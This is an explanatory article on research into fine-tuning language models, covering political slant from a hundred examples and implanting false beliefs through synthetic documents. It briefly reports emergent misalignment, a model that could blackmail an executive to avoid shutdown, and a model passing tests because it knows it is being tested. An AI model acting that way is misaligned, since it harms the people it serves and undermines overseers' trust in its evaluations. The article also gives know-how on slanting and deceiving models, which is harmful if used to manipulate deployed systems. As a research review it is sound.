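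The practical datasets shifted the model nearly as much with less data. A set of 62 business questions on topics such as pricing and portfolios produced about three quarters of the shift from the full economics data. Fifty answers from a human-resources consultant who favoured structural explanations of workplace problems shifted the model 0.15 to the left on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the smallest datasets in any of the studies here, but the 0.15 shift is far smaller than the reversals in the table above.

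Some of the fine-tuned models also gave extreme answers. The researchers asked eight plain questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" and sampled 20 answers to each. A judge rated 28 per cent of the right-leaning economics model's answers as extreme and 51 per cent of the country-music model's, compared with none of the original model's. The left-leaning economics model gave almost no extreme answers to these questions, but it sometimes defended political violence when other prompts invited radical answers.

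The tone of the training answers mattered as well as their content. When the team rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in a chatbot's usual friendly style but kept the same arguments, the average shift fell by more than a third, and the share of extreme answers to the eight questions fell to 2 per cent. A model may associate an austere academic tone with other opinions that a cheerful assistant wouldn't express.

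Mixing in ordinary data reduced the political shift more than it had for Chen and colleagues. With one generic example for every economics example, the leftward shift halved and the rightward shift nearly disappeared, remaining significant in two of ten subjects. The difference could be because Chen's mixture contained five times as many slanted answers, and those answers were openly political.

The team repeated the work on Gemma-3 12B and got smaller shifts of −0.04 and +0.09. On that measure, the dataset meant to be balanced moved Gemma further right than the right-leaning one did, so the judge's ratings are poor evidence of a specifically right-wing effect in this model. The result was clearer in a multiple-choice version, where the share of left-coded choices fell from 39 to 21 per cent after right-leaning training and to 32 per cent after balanced training.

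### Why a position might need so little data

Chen and colleagues' 100 answers contain fewer than 10,000 words, or roughly 13,000 tokens. That is about 1 per cent of the million tokens it took for Slocum and colleagues' models to begin accepting a false fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) still uses 10,000 documents for each fact it implants by training.

A common explanation is that the model already represents the viewpoint, so training only has to select it. Pretraining text includes many people arguing from the left and the right on most subjects, and a model has to learn both ways of talking to predict what comes next. It doesn't have to learn to write as if cakes bake at 450 °F, because almost nobody writes that way.

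One can express the idea by treating the model's answers as a mixture of viewpoints v, each with a weight w:

p(answer | question) = Σᵥ wᵥ · p(answer | question, v).

If training only changes the weights, each example multiplies the odds of the right-wing viewpoint against the left-wing one by

p(example | right) / p(example | left).

Suppose each right-leaning answer is three times as likely to come from a right-leaning viewpoint as from another. Ten such answers then multiply the odds of the right-leaning viewpoint by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The new weights on the viewpoints apply to every subject, so the slant spreads without further data. Reweighting cannot produce a false baking temperature, because no viewpoint in the mixture contains it. Training has to change one of the viewpoints instead. Real training adjusts billions of parameters and does not carry out this calculation, but the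 simplification yields predictions that the experiments can check.

The evidence supports two of them fairly well. Political slant does spread to topics the model wasn't trained on, and Chen's results for left-leaning data level off after 100 examples, as expected once one viewpoint dominates.

The mixture account also implies that a few examples in the prompt should select a viewpoint about as well as training does. Graham and colleagues' measure of amplification provides a test, and the result depends on the examples' political direction. Five left-leaning examples in the prompt moved GPT-4.1 by an average of 0.15 across ten subjects outside economics, compared with 0.21 after fine-tuning. Five right-leaning examples moved it by 0.01, compared with 0.21 after fine-tuning. The right-leaning prompt had this small effect even though it worked nearly as well as training on economics itself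 and explicitly instructed the model to keep the same perspective on all topics.

Selection can therefore account for most of the leftward shift, in a model that already leaned left. But fine-tuning produced a rightward shift that five examples could not. Perhaps the right-wing viewpoint started with so little weight that it needed more evidence, or perhaps OpenAI's post-training suppresses it and further training gradually undoes this. The researchers lean towards the second explanation for the most extreme answers.

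Emergent misalignment raises the same problem. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code and found that they then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Most likely, the models took on the character of someone who would write such code. Graham and colleagues put examples of the insecure code in a prompt instead, and the model stayed well-behaved. A follow-up by the same group, listed by MATS, a research fellowship, trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, the model adopted the goals of the murderous version. Its fine-tuning data had not described those goals, so they must have come from its earlier training.

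The most detailed support for selection comes from a study of beliefs about the self, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one of six beliefs, for example that the speaker is incapable or unlovable. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the reactions.

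Clinicians had written a questionnaire about 96 situations, with six replies to each, one per belief. It covered topics that the training reactions did not, such as how a person copes, what they remember and how they explain events. In all ten models, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from about 17 per cent. The models shifted mostly towards the trained belief, rather than just becoming gloomier or more cheerful overall.

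Wu and colleagues then calculated the direction in which training had changed a model's activations and added it to the untrained model's activations. At best, this produced shifts 30 to 60 per cent as large as those from training, depending on the model. The untrained weights evidently already turn that direction into a consistent set of replies, as one would expect if training selects something already present. However, the beliefs are not political. The effect also differs from emergent misalignment, since at most 0.1 per cent of the trained models' answers to standard test questions were misaligned, against 9 to 17 per cent for models that other researchers had trained to show it.

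Two results fit the explanation badly. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 99 answers naming favourite sports teams from the American South, and trained a second copy on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states. If the model inferred what kind of person favours those teams, the first copy should have become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, about a hundred examples changed both copies' political ratings considerably, but in much the same way and without giving either a recognisable position. Both supported abortion and the right to bear arms more strongly than before.

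*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* adds that the shift from training on liberal or conservative conversations weakens as questions move further from the training material. If a single set of weights controlled a whole viewpoint, the shift would be as strong on distant subjects as on near ones. Graham's country-music and classical-music models also suggest that training selects a type of person, whose opinions need not match any party's. The classical-music model, which had learned to answer like a snobbish professor, moved right on relationships and slightly left on the environment.

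The format of the training data could also explain some of the gap between facts and politics. The political studies train on questions and answers, while most work on false facts trains on documents. In a large experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 models, *From Style to Facts* found that question-and-answer data taught new knowledge much better than articles did, and called the contrast between customising a model and teaching it facts "a distinction without a difference". But Slocum and colleagues found conversations only about as effective as documents for implanting facts, so format probably doesn't account for a hundredfold difference. Training one model on 100 answers that state a new fact and another on 100 slanted answers, with the same recipe and equally demanding tests, would settle the question.

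### A worldview or a way of answering?

Political questionnaires are convenient, but they may measure how a model fills in questionnaires rather than its politics. The model has to answer with a letter or a number and is often told not to explain itself. Small changes to the question can alter its choice. Terry cites a study of nine models in which rewording survey questions changed the answers, and every model favoured whichever option came last.

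Terry's models show that a rating alone can be poor evidence of a political belief. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 almost every time, while both fine-tuned copies sometimes answered 1, which a survey of ratings alone would have recorded as a change of belief. When asked to explain the 1, a copy might defend it, say that it had meant 9, or argue that marriage equality is a basic right. Some explanations, especially from the copy trained on coastal teams, were nonsense. Terry suggests that the training may mainly have taught the model to state opinions, which the original usually denied having, or may simply have made it less coherent.

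*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) separates ratings from prose more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the answer options that Americans choose in Pew surveys, one subject at a time. Training on almost any subject brought the model's choices closer to people's choices on nearly all the others, but its free-form answers showed no visible change. The model had learned to pick answer letters in a more human pattern, which could be mistaken for a political outlook spreading across subjects.

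Training on prose does change multiple-choice answers, as it did for Graham's models, which were trained only on prose. On 159 questions that forced a choice between a left-coded and a right-coded option, the right-leaning economics model chose the left-coded one 23 per cent of the time, and the left-leaning model chose it 84 per cent of the time. A program read off the letter of each answer, so no judge's political sympathies could have affected the result.

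The same models moved much less on 1,506 questions from Pew surveys. There the score was

closeness to Democrats' answers − closeness to Republicans' answers,

and it went from +0.047 to +0.008 after right-leaning economics and to +0.072 after left-leaning economics. These numbers look tiny, but this score can never exceed the average distance between the two parties' own answers, and on many survey questions Democrats and Republicans don't differ much. On the more recent of two surveys about guns, where they do, the left-leaning model scored +0.21 and the right-leaning one −0.03.

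Some of the shift may be only word association. Graham and colleagues asked their models 160 nonpolitical questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. Models with right-wing training became somewhat more likely to choose right, clockwise and starboard.

Wu and colleagues' questionnaire has a similar weakness, which they report. They measured each reply's score under a neutral question and subtracted it from the reply's score in the real situation. This reduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B from more than 20 points to 6, and the shift no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the apparent judgement about each situation was a general preference for a certain kind of reply.

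Tests that don't ask for an opinion give stronger evidence that a model has taken on a belief. Wu and colleagues gave their models factual questions with the option of answering "I don't know". On questions that both could answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable chose that option about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The training data had included no factual questions, so a habit of picking gloomy replies on a questionnaire can't easily explain this result.

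*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations changed their performance on a task measuring gender bias, although the task did not ask for their political views. The same researchers also trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the sentiment of the models' answers to questions about those subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behavior in other tasks. In that comparison, preferences the models were trained to state as their own affected their behavior more than facts that only appeared in training documents.

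## How deep does an implanted belief go?

A model trained on synthetic documents about a plausible false claim will use the claim in tasks that never mention it and defend it in an argument. A classifier that reads the model's activations may even fail to distinguish the claim from real knowledge. A claim that contradicts basic science is implanted less deeply. The model repeats it and may calculate with it, but often identifies it as wrong when asked to find the error in a text.

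Most of the evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who measure what they call belief depth. They divide it into generality (whether the model applies the claim in other contexts), robustness (whether the model maintains the claim when challenged) and internal representation (whether the activations for the claim resemble those for true statements). They compared SDF with two methods that need less compute, using their 24 claims from the four plausibility classes and mostly implanting one claim at a time.

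### Prompting and knowledge editing

The first method used for comparison was a system prompt. For each claim, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts that were as convincing as it could make them, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. This did better than either pasting the universe context into the prompt or adding 20 sample exchanges, eight of which asserted the claim.

The second rival was AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method. To use it, the researchers split each story into single sentences. In one story, Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment against abortion rights in 2022. AlphaEdit looks up a fact by the activation at the last token of the sentence's subject, and that activation also contains information about every earlier word. If the sentence is only "the amendment passed by 52 to 48", the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. But if the sentence specifies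 which amendment, where and when, the edit attaches the new fact to that whole phrase. Slocum and colleagues tried writing many versions of each sentence to compensate, but this didn't consistently improve the results.

### Using the claim elsewhere

To test whether the belief generalized, the researchers gave the models practical tasks, asked about consequences of the claim, and requested Fermi estimates (rough calculations from several guessed quantities). In one practical task, a user wants to repair a trading algorithm and mentions that small investors seem to place orders around certain percentage levels. The model trained on the Fibonacci story and the prompted model both built their plans on Dr Marconi's invented research. The edited model mentioned Fibonacci levels, which real traders also use, but not the supposed psychology behind them.

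In general, prompting and SDF both produced models that used the implanted claims in all three kinds of task, and editing did not. The main exception was egregious claims, which models used less reliably in practical tasks. Even these could affect answers on distant topics. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Claims about events after the knowledge cutoff are less informative, because the model already tended to favour the false version before training. It also declined to answer half the direct questions about these events before training, compared with 20 per cent afterwards.

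A model can mention a claim without the claim affecting its conclusion, as one set of published answers illustrates. The researchers asked models to estimate the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model cited the invented brain scans as a reason for the field's growth and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the Fibonacci effect, but its estimate of $23 million was almost the same as that of the edited model, which ignored the claim. These are single answers, so the difference could be chance. Still, a judge looking for agreement with the claim could count the prompted answer as a success.

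The SDF models also gave the false answer just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, even though all the training documents were in English. The prompted models did too, so generality alone does not show that training implants a belief more deeply than prompting does.

### Holding on to it under challenge

In one test of robustness, the system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. One of the false beliefs was that Kansas voters had passed the 2022 amendment, which they in fact rejected, with 59 per cent against. After the warning, the prompted model said that voters had rejected it, while the SDF model still said that it had passed.

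In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns. The SDF models usually kept their position, except on some egregious claims, and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the universe context. The prompted models often gave in. However, the debate may have been easier to withstand than it sounds. In the published Kansas example, the opponent asks the SDF model how such a narrow margin could have had such immediate legal effects, but never cites the real result. The model agrees that the situation is complicated and keeps its position. In a separate test, the researchers confronted models with real facts that contradicted the implanted claim. The SDF models still kept the claim, often saying that the matter required a nuanced understanding.

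Detailed evidence had much more effect. A model's belief in the false claim fell substantially when its web search returned the true universe context. The same text had less effect when a user supplied it, and the least effect in the system prompt. The drop after a web search is weak evidence that the belief was shallow, because a search result containing the false context misled the untrained model to a similar degree on most kinds of claim. Models seem to defer to authoritative text in front of them, whether or not it is right. This limits how well an implanted belief can last in a model that can search the web.

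The critique test gave the clearest failures. The researchers showed a model an answer that asserted the implanted claim and asked what was false in it. SDF models typically missed the planted error unless the claim was very implausible. One model was trained on a false inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. It used this law in physics problems, but correctly identified it as the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models were somewhat better at finding such errors when told that a different model had written the text.

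The two requests probably draw on different knowledge. A physics problem needs a formula, and training has made the false one easiest to produce. When asked to find an error, the model knows to look for something wrong, and an inverse cube law conflicts with everything else it has learned about orbits. The Kansas result has few such conflicts, so the model has less evidence that it is false. By the working definition of belief used here, the model believes the gravity claim only to a limited degree.

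### Could the model be pretending?

An ordinary model told to pretend that honey spoils had scored 100 per cent on the earlier question-based measures, so an SDF model might also be pretending. In the first of two checks, Slocum and colleagues told a model without SDF training to pretend that each false claim was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning, while the SDF models withstood that challenge. In the honey experiment, the model told to pretend had faced two other challenges and its score had barely dropped, so the result may depend on how the challenge is worded.

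The second check used situations in which a false answer would cause harm. A model that is only pretending has a reason to stop in these situations, because its developers trained it to avoid harm. On subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model abandoned the falsehood much more often than the SDF model.

The honey experiment's author had earlier tried the same idea with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, using questions that made clear the user would drink it undiluted. The results were not what the author expected, and Sam Marks of Anthropic, who worked on both SDF studies, suspected that the model had hardly learned the claim. The author also noticed that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gave harmful answers inside a fictional scenario even when the scenario was labeled as fiction. Some models therefore keep playing a role even when it does harm, so the second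 check is good evidence that a model isn't pretending, but not proof.

### More time to reason

A model that reasons for longer might notice that an implanted claim conflicts with the rest of its knowledge. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Two claims were egregious, two were subtle, and two were about events before the model's knowledge cutoff.

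The researchers used four methods to vary how much the model reasoned. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, or told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day. They also forced an exact length by cutting off long reasoning and preventing the model from ending short reasoning. In every version, they told the model to think critically, question the reliability of its knowledge and look for contradictions.

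None of the methods consistently reduced belief for any of the three classes. Longer reasoning didn't help much, even when the prompt contained both the true and false universe contexts and the model had to choose between them. The model switched between the two during its reasoning at most 10 per cent of the time. When it did, it usually switched to the true context for egregious claims and to the false one for more plausible claims. In one example about cakes, Qwen wrote that 350 °F is common advice but then chose 450 °F.

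The longest reasoning in these tests was 1,200 tokens, or about two pages of text, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning has not rewarded models for questioning firmly held beliefs. They acknowledge that later models might learn to question them, in which case these results would no longer apply.

### What probes find in the activations

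Slocum and colleagues trained their ordinary probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. It takes the model's activations **a** at the last token of a statement and calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant b. They then applied it to statements about the implanted claims. After SDF, the probe mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious claims.

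The probe did the same for prompted models, even though those models gave up their claims under pressure. A claim can therefore pass an ordinary probe without being held firmly. The probe may be detecting what the model treats as true in the current conversation.

The adversarial probe is a stricter test because it is trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. If the model represents implanted falsehoods in some common, distinctive way, the probe can learn that pattern from the other subjects and detect it in the new one. The implanted true claims matter because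 without them a probe could succeed by detecting anything the model had recently learned from synthetic documents.

This probe labelled most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it failed on all the claims about events after the cutoff and on three of the five about events before it. When the researchers left out the implanted true claims, the probe could use traces of synthetic training, and it identified more of the claims about events before the cutoff as false. It still mostly failed on two of those and on all the claims about events after the cutoff.

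A model could represent a claim differently and still believe it. People can often distinguish what they read last week from what they learned at school without doubting either. Slocum and colleagues examined what the adversarial probe was using with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can try to interpret. Some features responded to false statements such as conspiracy theories, as one would expect if the model disbelieved the claims. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have been recognising their tone.

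The probe's failure to detect some claims doesn't prove that the model believes them either. The probe tested for a single direction in one layer of a fairly small model, so it could have missed a more complicated difference.

### The surface-layer objection

When Wang and colleagues published the method in April 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the implanted beliefs would be brittle. He thought the false claims would often sit in a surface layer of ready responses, while the model's character coped with them in unhelpful ways. Beneath that layer, the part of the model that predicts text had probably already detected that the documents sounded synthetic. He compared such a model to Communist Party members in the Soviet Union, who learned what the newspaper Pravda printed and repeated it on suitable occasions without necessarily believing it. He expected that a model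 reflecting on its implanted facts might recognise many of them as lies.

Marks replied that the assistant adopts claims from documents that look like web pages, without being trained to recite them. When the researchers told a model about the technique and asked for the truth, it still gave the implanted answers and could not identify which of its beliefs were synthetic. He and Kulveit agreed that the question was empirical. Kulveit pointed out that developers had trained some models to say they had no goals or self-awareness, and that users could sometimes lead those models to doubt it.

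The later results support Marks on plausible claims. Neither a full description of SDF in the system prompt nor longer reasoning lowered the models' belief. Kulveit was right that models can recognise the documents as synthetic, but they still believed the contents. His account fits the egregious claims better, since the model trained on a false law of gravity repeats it in one setting and rejects it in another.

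Kulveit also worried that deliberately using fine-tuning to deceive a model would teach it to doubt even its most reliable source of information. Models already encounter lies in web pages and users' messages, but he argued that fine-tuning is closer to direct instruction. Marks thought most of the danger came from using the method in widely deployed models, and that developers could reduce it by disclosing what they had done. He compared this to a virology professor who warns students on the first day that the course contains some false information, included to hinder anyone planning a weapon. Kulveit answered that the model would learn from the warning itself that its trainers might lie to it.

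Fabien Roger, another Anthropic researcher who worked on the original study, considered the behavioural tests decent evidence about the models of the time. But he would not trust them with a powerful model that knew it was being tested, because such a model could give the expected answers. He proposed teaching a model 100 false facts, training it to tell true from false on 50 of them, and checking whether it could then sort the other 50. Training is a very efficient way to make a model use whatever it knows, so a model with any general way to recognise its implanted beliefs should learn to apply it to the remaining facts. Roger expected the models in the 2025 study to learn to spot the falsehoods, and so fail the test.

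The adversarial probe is a weaker version of Roger's test, because it trains only a simple classifier and leaves the model unchanged. It still picked out most of the implanted falsehoods. Training the whole model should be at least as effective, so most of the falsehoods would probably fail Roger's test. We don't yet know whether the most plausible ones would pass.

### Believing whatever the prompt contains

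SDF needs a separate training run for each new false belief or set of beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, which Roger co-wrote, describes an attempt to replace these runs with one. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 false facts, placing each document's fact in a special field of the system prompt. Afterwards, an operator should be able to put any new fact in that field and have the model treat it as something it already knew.

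An untrained model sometimes goes along with a false fact in its prompt, but it almost always says where the fact came from. The researchers count such answers as failures, even if the remark appears only in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The increase is roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of facts n, so between the last two points

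belief rate ≈ 0.65 + 0.105 · log₁₀(n/100).

Each tenfold increase in training facts added about ten percentage points. Most of the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The rates were lower on false statements from two public collections, but they also rose with more training.

On Fermi estimates and questions about consequences, the model used a fact from the field nearly as often as an SDF model trained on that fact alone. The exception was events after the knowledge cutoff, which are the easiest claims to implant with documents. Here the model had no earlier knowledge of them and tended to cite the prompt as its source. In practical tasks, it also named its source much more often than an SDF model did.

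The beliefs were also easier to dislodge. In one test, the user told the model twice that it was wrong, citing authoritative sources the second time. The newly trained model kept the false fact in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. Separately trained SDF models resisted such pressure better.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the figure to 55 per cent and brought the model level with SDF on some tests. But the reward closely matched the main measure of belief, so the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt. Another reason for caution is that a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90 per cent of the time after the initial training, but at most 20 per cent of its answers acted on them without citing the prompt.

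To look for hidden disbelief, the team used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words. They counted how many of the ten strongest words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken", just after the model read the fact. The original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. An SDF model reading its own implanted fact averaged 0.01, as did the newly trained model for false facts in the field.

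This may be compatible with the adversarial probe's finding that most implanted claims look different from true ones, because the lens checks only for a fixed list of words, whereas the probe searches for any difference that separates the two. An implanted fact could therefore differ from a true one in a way that reflects its synthetic origin but has nothing to do with the word "false". The lens is also a limited measure of belief. Before reinforcement learning, its readings did not predict which facts the model would keep under pressure, though afterwards they did to some extent.

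The team hoped to use the method to study how models behave when they believe something false about their own situation. In early trials, the model acted as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Stating in the field that the scenario was real did not clearly change the model's behaviour, and neither did putting the same text in the ordinary system prompt.

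### Effects on other beliefs

Someone who comes to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F should change some related opinions and leave unrelated ones alone. The study of Llama 3 models mentioned earlier, which used versions with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, tested whether the same happens in a language model. It trained each model on one of three egregious claims, then used a probe to estimate the probability the model assigned to the claim, to 20 related statements that the claim made more likely, and to 20 unrelated ones. The table shows the average estimates before and after training.

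| Implanted claim | 3B: the claim | 3B: related statements | 8B: the claim | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 450 °F, with frozen butter | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| The results of calculations depend on location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

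The larger model kept its unrelated beliefs steadier. Its scores for related statements rose clearly only for the claim about calculations. For that claim, scores for the negations of the related statements also fell, as they should, from 0.54 to 0.28.

These numbers are rough. The probe gave the statement about the invented planet a probability of 0.94 before the smaller model was trained on anything about it, so the probe was probably responding to how plausible the statement sounded. The models were also much smaller than the one Slocum and colleagues used when they found that implanted claims influenced estimates on distantly related questions.

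The same study measured how well the probe separated obvious truths, such as the Great Wall being in China, from obvious falsehoods, such as Shakespeare having written *The Hunger Games*. In the 8B model, the gap between the average probabilities the probe gave the two groups was 0.88 before training and between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false documents. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematical solutions, which contained no falsehoods, reduced it to 0.75. Some of the damage to the model's general grasp of truth may therefore come from training on any narrow and unusual set of texts.

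*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found more specific damage to how models tell real things from fictional ones. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including an invented mineral called orrenite and an invented river called the Ondari. The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. Across 25 SDF models, each trained on a single false fact, the average was 0.34. These models still recognised real things as real and mostly recognised famous fictions such as Hogwarts as fictional. Training on thousands of confident documents about one false thing apparently made them more likely to accept other unfamiliar names as real.

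The model trained to believe facts in its prompt was less affected, at 0.12, although its training covered many more falsehoods. The relevant fact was always in its prompt during training, and its training data also included true facts and ordinary conversations. Neither kind of training noticeably lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

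### Bringing the fact up unasked

Slocum and colleagues found that SDF can make a model mention its implanted fact where it doesn't belong. One implanted claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had performed strongly in trials and won unanimous approval from American regulators. When a user asked how the regulator assesses drugs for rare neurological diseases, a model trained on this claim offered Relyvrio as an example and cited an impressive figure for its benefits. It could even bring up the drug when someone asked for career advice in health policy.

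This happens because every synthetic document is about the same subject. A model can predict such documents better if it treats that subject as likely from the first word, and this bias remains after training. The researchers could see the bias in a small Qwen model's activations on unrelated web pages. They subtracted the original model's average activations from the trained model's, and the difference translated into words about the implanted fact. When they added more of this difference to the trained model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training documents.

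The standard recipe limits how often the model brings up the implanted subject by adding web pages to the training data and putting a tag, which is excluded from the loss, before the synthetic documents. The tag is more effective, because the model can learn to write about the subject after the tag without writing about it everywhere. Mentions increased when the researchers left out the web pages, and belief weakened on some tests when they included the tag in the loss. Cutting the number of synthetic documents from 40,000 to 8,000 also reduced mentions, but it reduced belief too. Even with both the web pages and the tag, the trained models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

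A model can name the subject of a false belief it was trained on without recognizing that the belief is false. When the researchers told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on something false and asked what it might be, some named the right subject, but they named it about as often when told that the information was true. Their guesses reflected how prominent the subject was, and they showed no sign of doubting the information. The two remedies almost eliminated correct guesses in response to a single question, although a second model could sometimes still get the first to name the subject by questioning it for four turns.

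Asking models a simpler question, whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs, worked better. They often named the implanted claim, probably because so many of the training documents had called it surprising. Slocum and colleagues advise researchers who want to keep an implanted belief hidden to check that their documents don't call it surprising.

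## Does an implanted belief survive later training?

Fine-tuning a model on unrelated subjects often removes facts added by knowledge editing. Knowledge from large sets of synthetic documents seems to last better, since models can still state it after more training. But fewer than 200 contrary examples can stop a model from acting on it. Nobody seems to have published the simplest test, which is to implant a false fact with SDF, train the model on something else and measure the belief again. Slocum and colleagues tested belief depth without training the models further.

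The effect of later training probably depends on how closely it relates to the belief. Suppose a model believes cakes bake at 450 °F, and a hospital fine-tunes it on patient letters. The letters don't mention baking, so the belief should fade only if the training happens to disturb the weights that encode it. General post-training covers much of what an assistant does, so it may include a few questions about ovens. It also changes when the model uses what it knows. Training on the correct temperature should change the model's answer quickly, but it might leave the false belief in the weights.

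### A pull towards the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a model disturbed by further training tends to return to what it learned from the data it saw most of. They treat the model as a way of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so lowering the training loss also shortens the compressed text. A model of limited size that must compress several datasets together saves the most space by fitting the largest one well.

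In their simplified version, the model learns the average of the datasets' probabilities, weighted by size:

p = Σᵢ pᵢ · |Dᵢ| / Σᵢ |Dᵢ|.

They then add a little new data and calculate how much worse the model fits each of the older datasets. Under an assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts, the loss of fit Δ is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, so that, up to a constant factor,

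|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂.

Ji and colleagues compare a model trained on two datasets to two springs joined end to end. Further training pulls on both with the same force, and the weaker spring, which represents the smaller dataset, stretches further. A standard run of synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses 20 million tokens, while TinyLlama, a small model they tested, was pretrained on 3 trillion. If the analogy held exactly for a model trained on both, further training would harm its fit to the synthetic documents 150,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

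That figure is hard to believe for an implanted fact. The calculation pools all the data, but training happens in order and recent data has more influence. Otherwise, 20 million tokens could hardly have changed the model's belief about baking cakes. Most of the pretraining text also has nothing to do with ovens. A more modest reading is that countless recipes support the true temperature and only the synthetic documents support the false one, so a disturbance is more likely to dislodge the false one. If the claim concerns an obscure official, the model may have no earlier answer to return to.

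The experiments tested behaviour rather than factual beliefs. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although in the closest comparison the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so these results are weak evidence that fine-tuned models tend to revert to the original.

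In a more convincing experiment, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews were more positive before the negative training, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. The same happened with safe and unsafe conversations. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If facts behave the same way, implanting a belief with more documents won't necessarily make it last longer, but there seems to be no published test of this.

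### Training on unrelated data

The best evidence on whether implanted beliefs survive training on unrelated data comes from knowledge editing. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into several models, fine-tuned them on common-sense or multi-step questions, and tested the edits again. They covered 254 combinations of model, method and data, including comparison models. In Llama2-7B, 1,000 edits made with AlphaEdit worked 93 per cent of the time before fine-tuning. This fell to 50 per cent after fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter and 24 per cent after fine-tuning all the weights. But in GPT-J, an older open model, fine-tuning all the weights only lowered the success rate of 1,000 edits made with another method, MEMIT, from 99.1 to 98.7 per cent.

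An edit contains about the same amount of information whichever method inserts it, so dataset size can't explain such differences. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because the method changes the weights only in directions that barely affect what the model already knows. Fine-tuning can then overwrite the changes in those directions without raising the fine-tuning loss.

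Many edits that later training seems to erase may partly persist. Adapter training after 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J reduced the edits' success rate by 30 percentage points on a question-answering dataset. The rate fell by only 5 points on another dataset, where an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. The datasets contain different facts, but the gap suggests that a model can stop giving an edited answer yet still assign it a higher probability than the original.

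A belief implanted through SDF might survive later training better than an edit, since the model has learned it from thousands of documents in many contexts. It might also fade like the passages in Chang and colleagues' pretraining experiment, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

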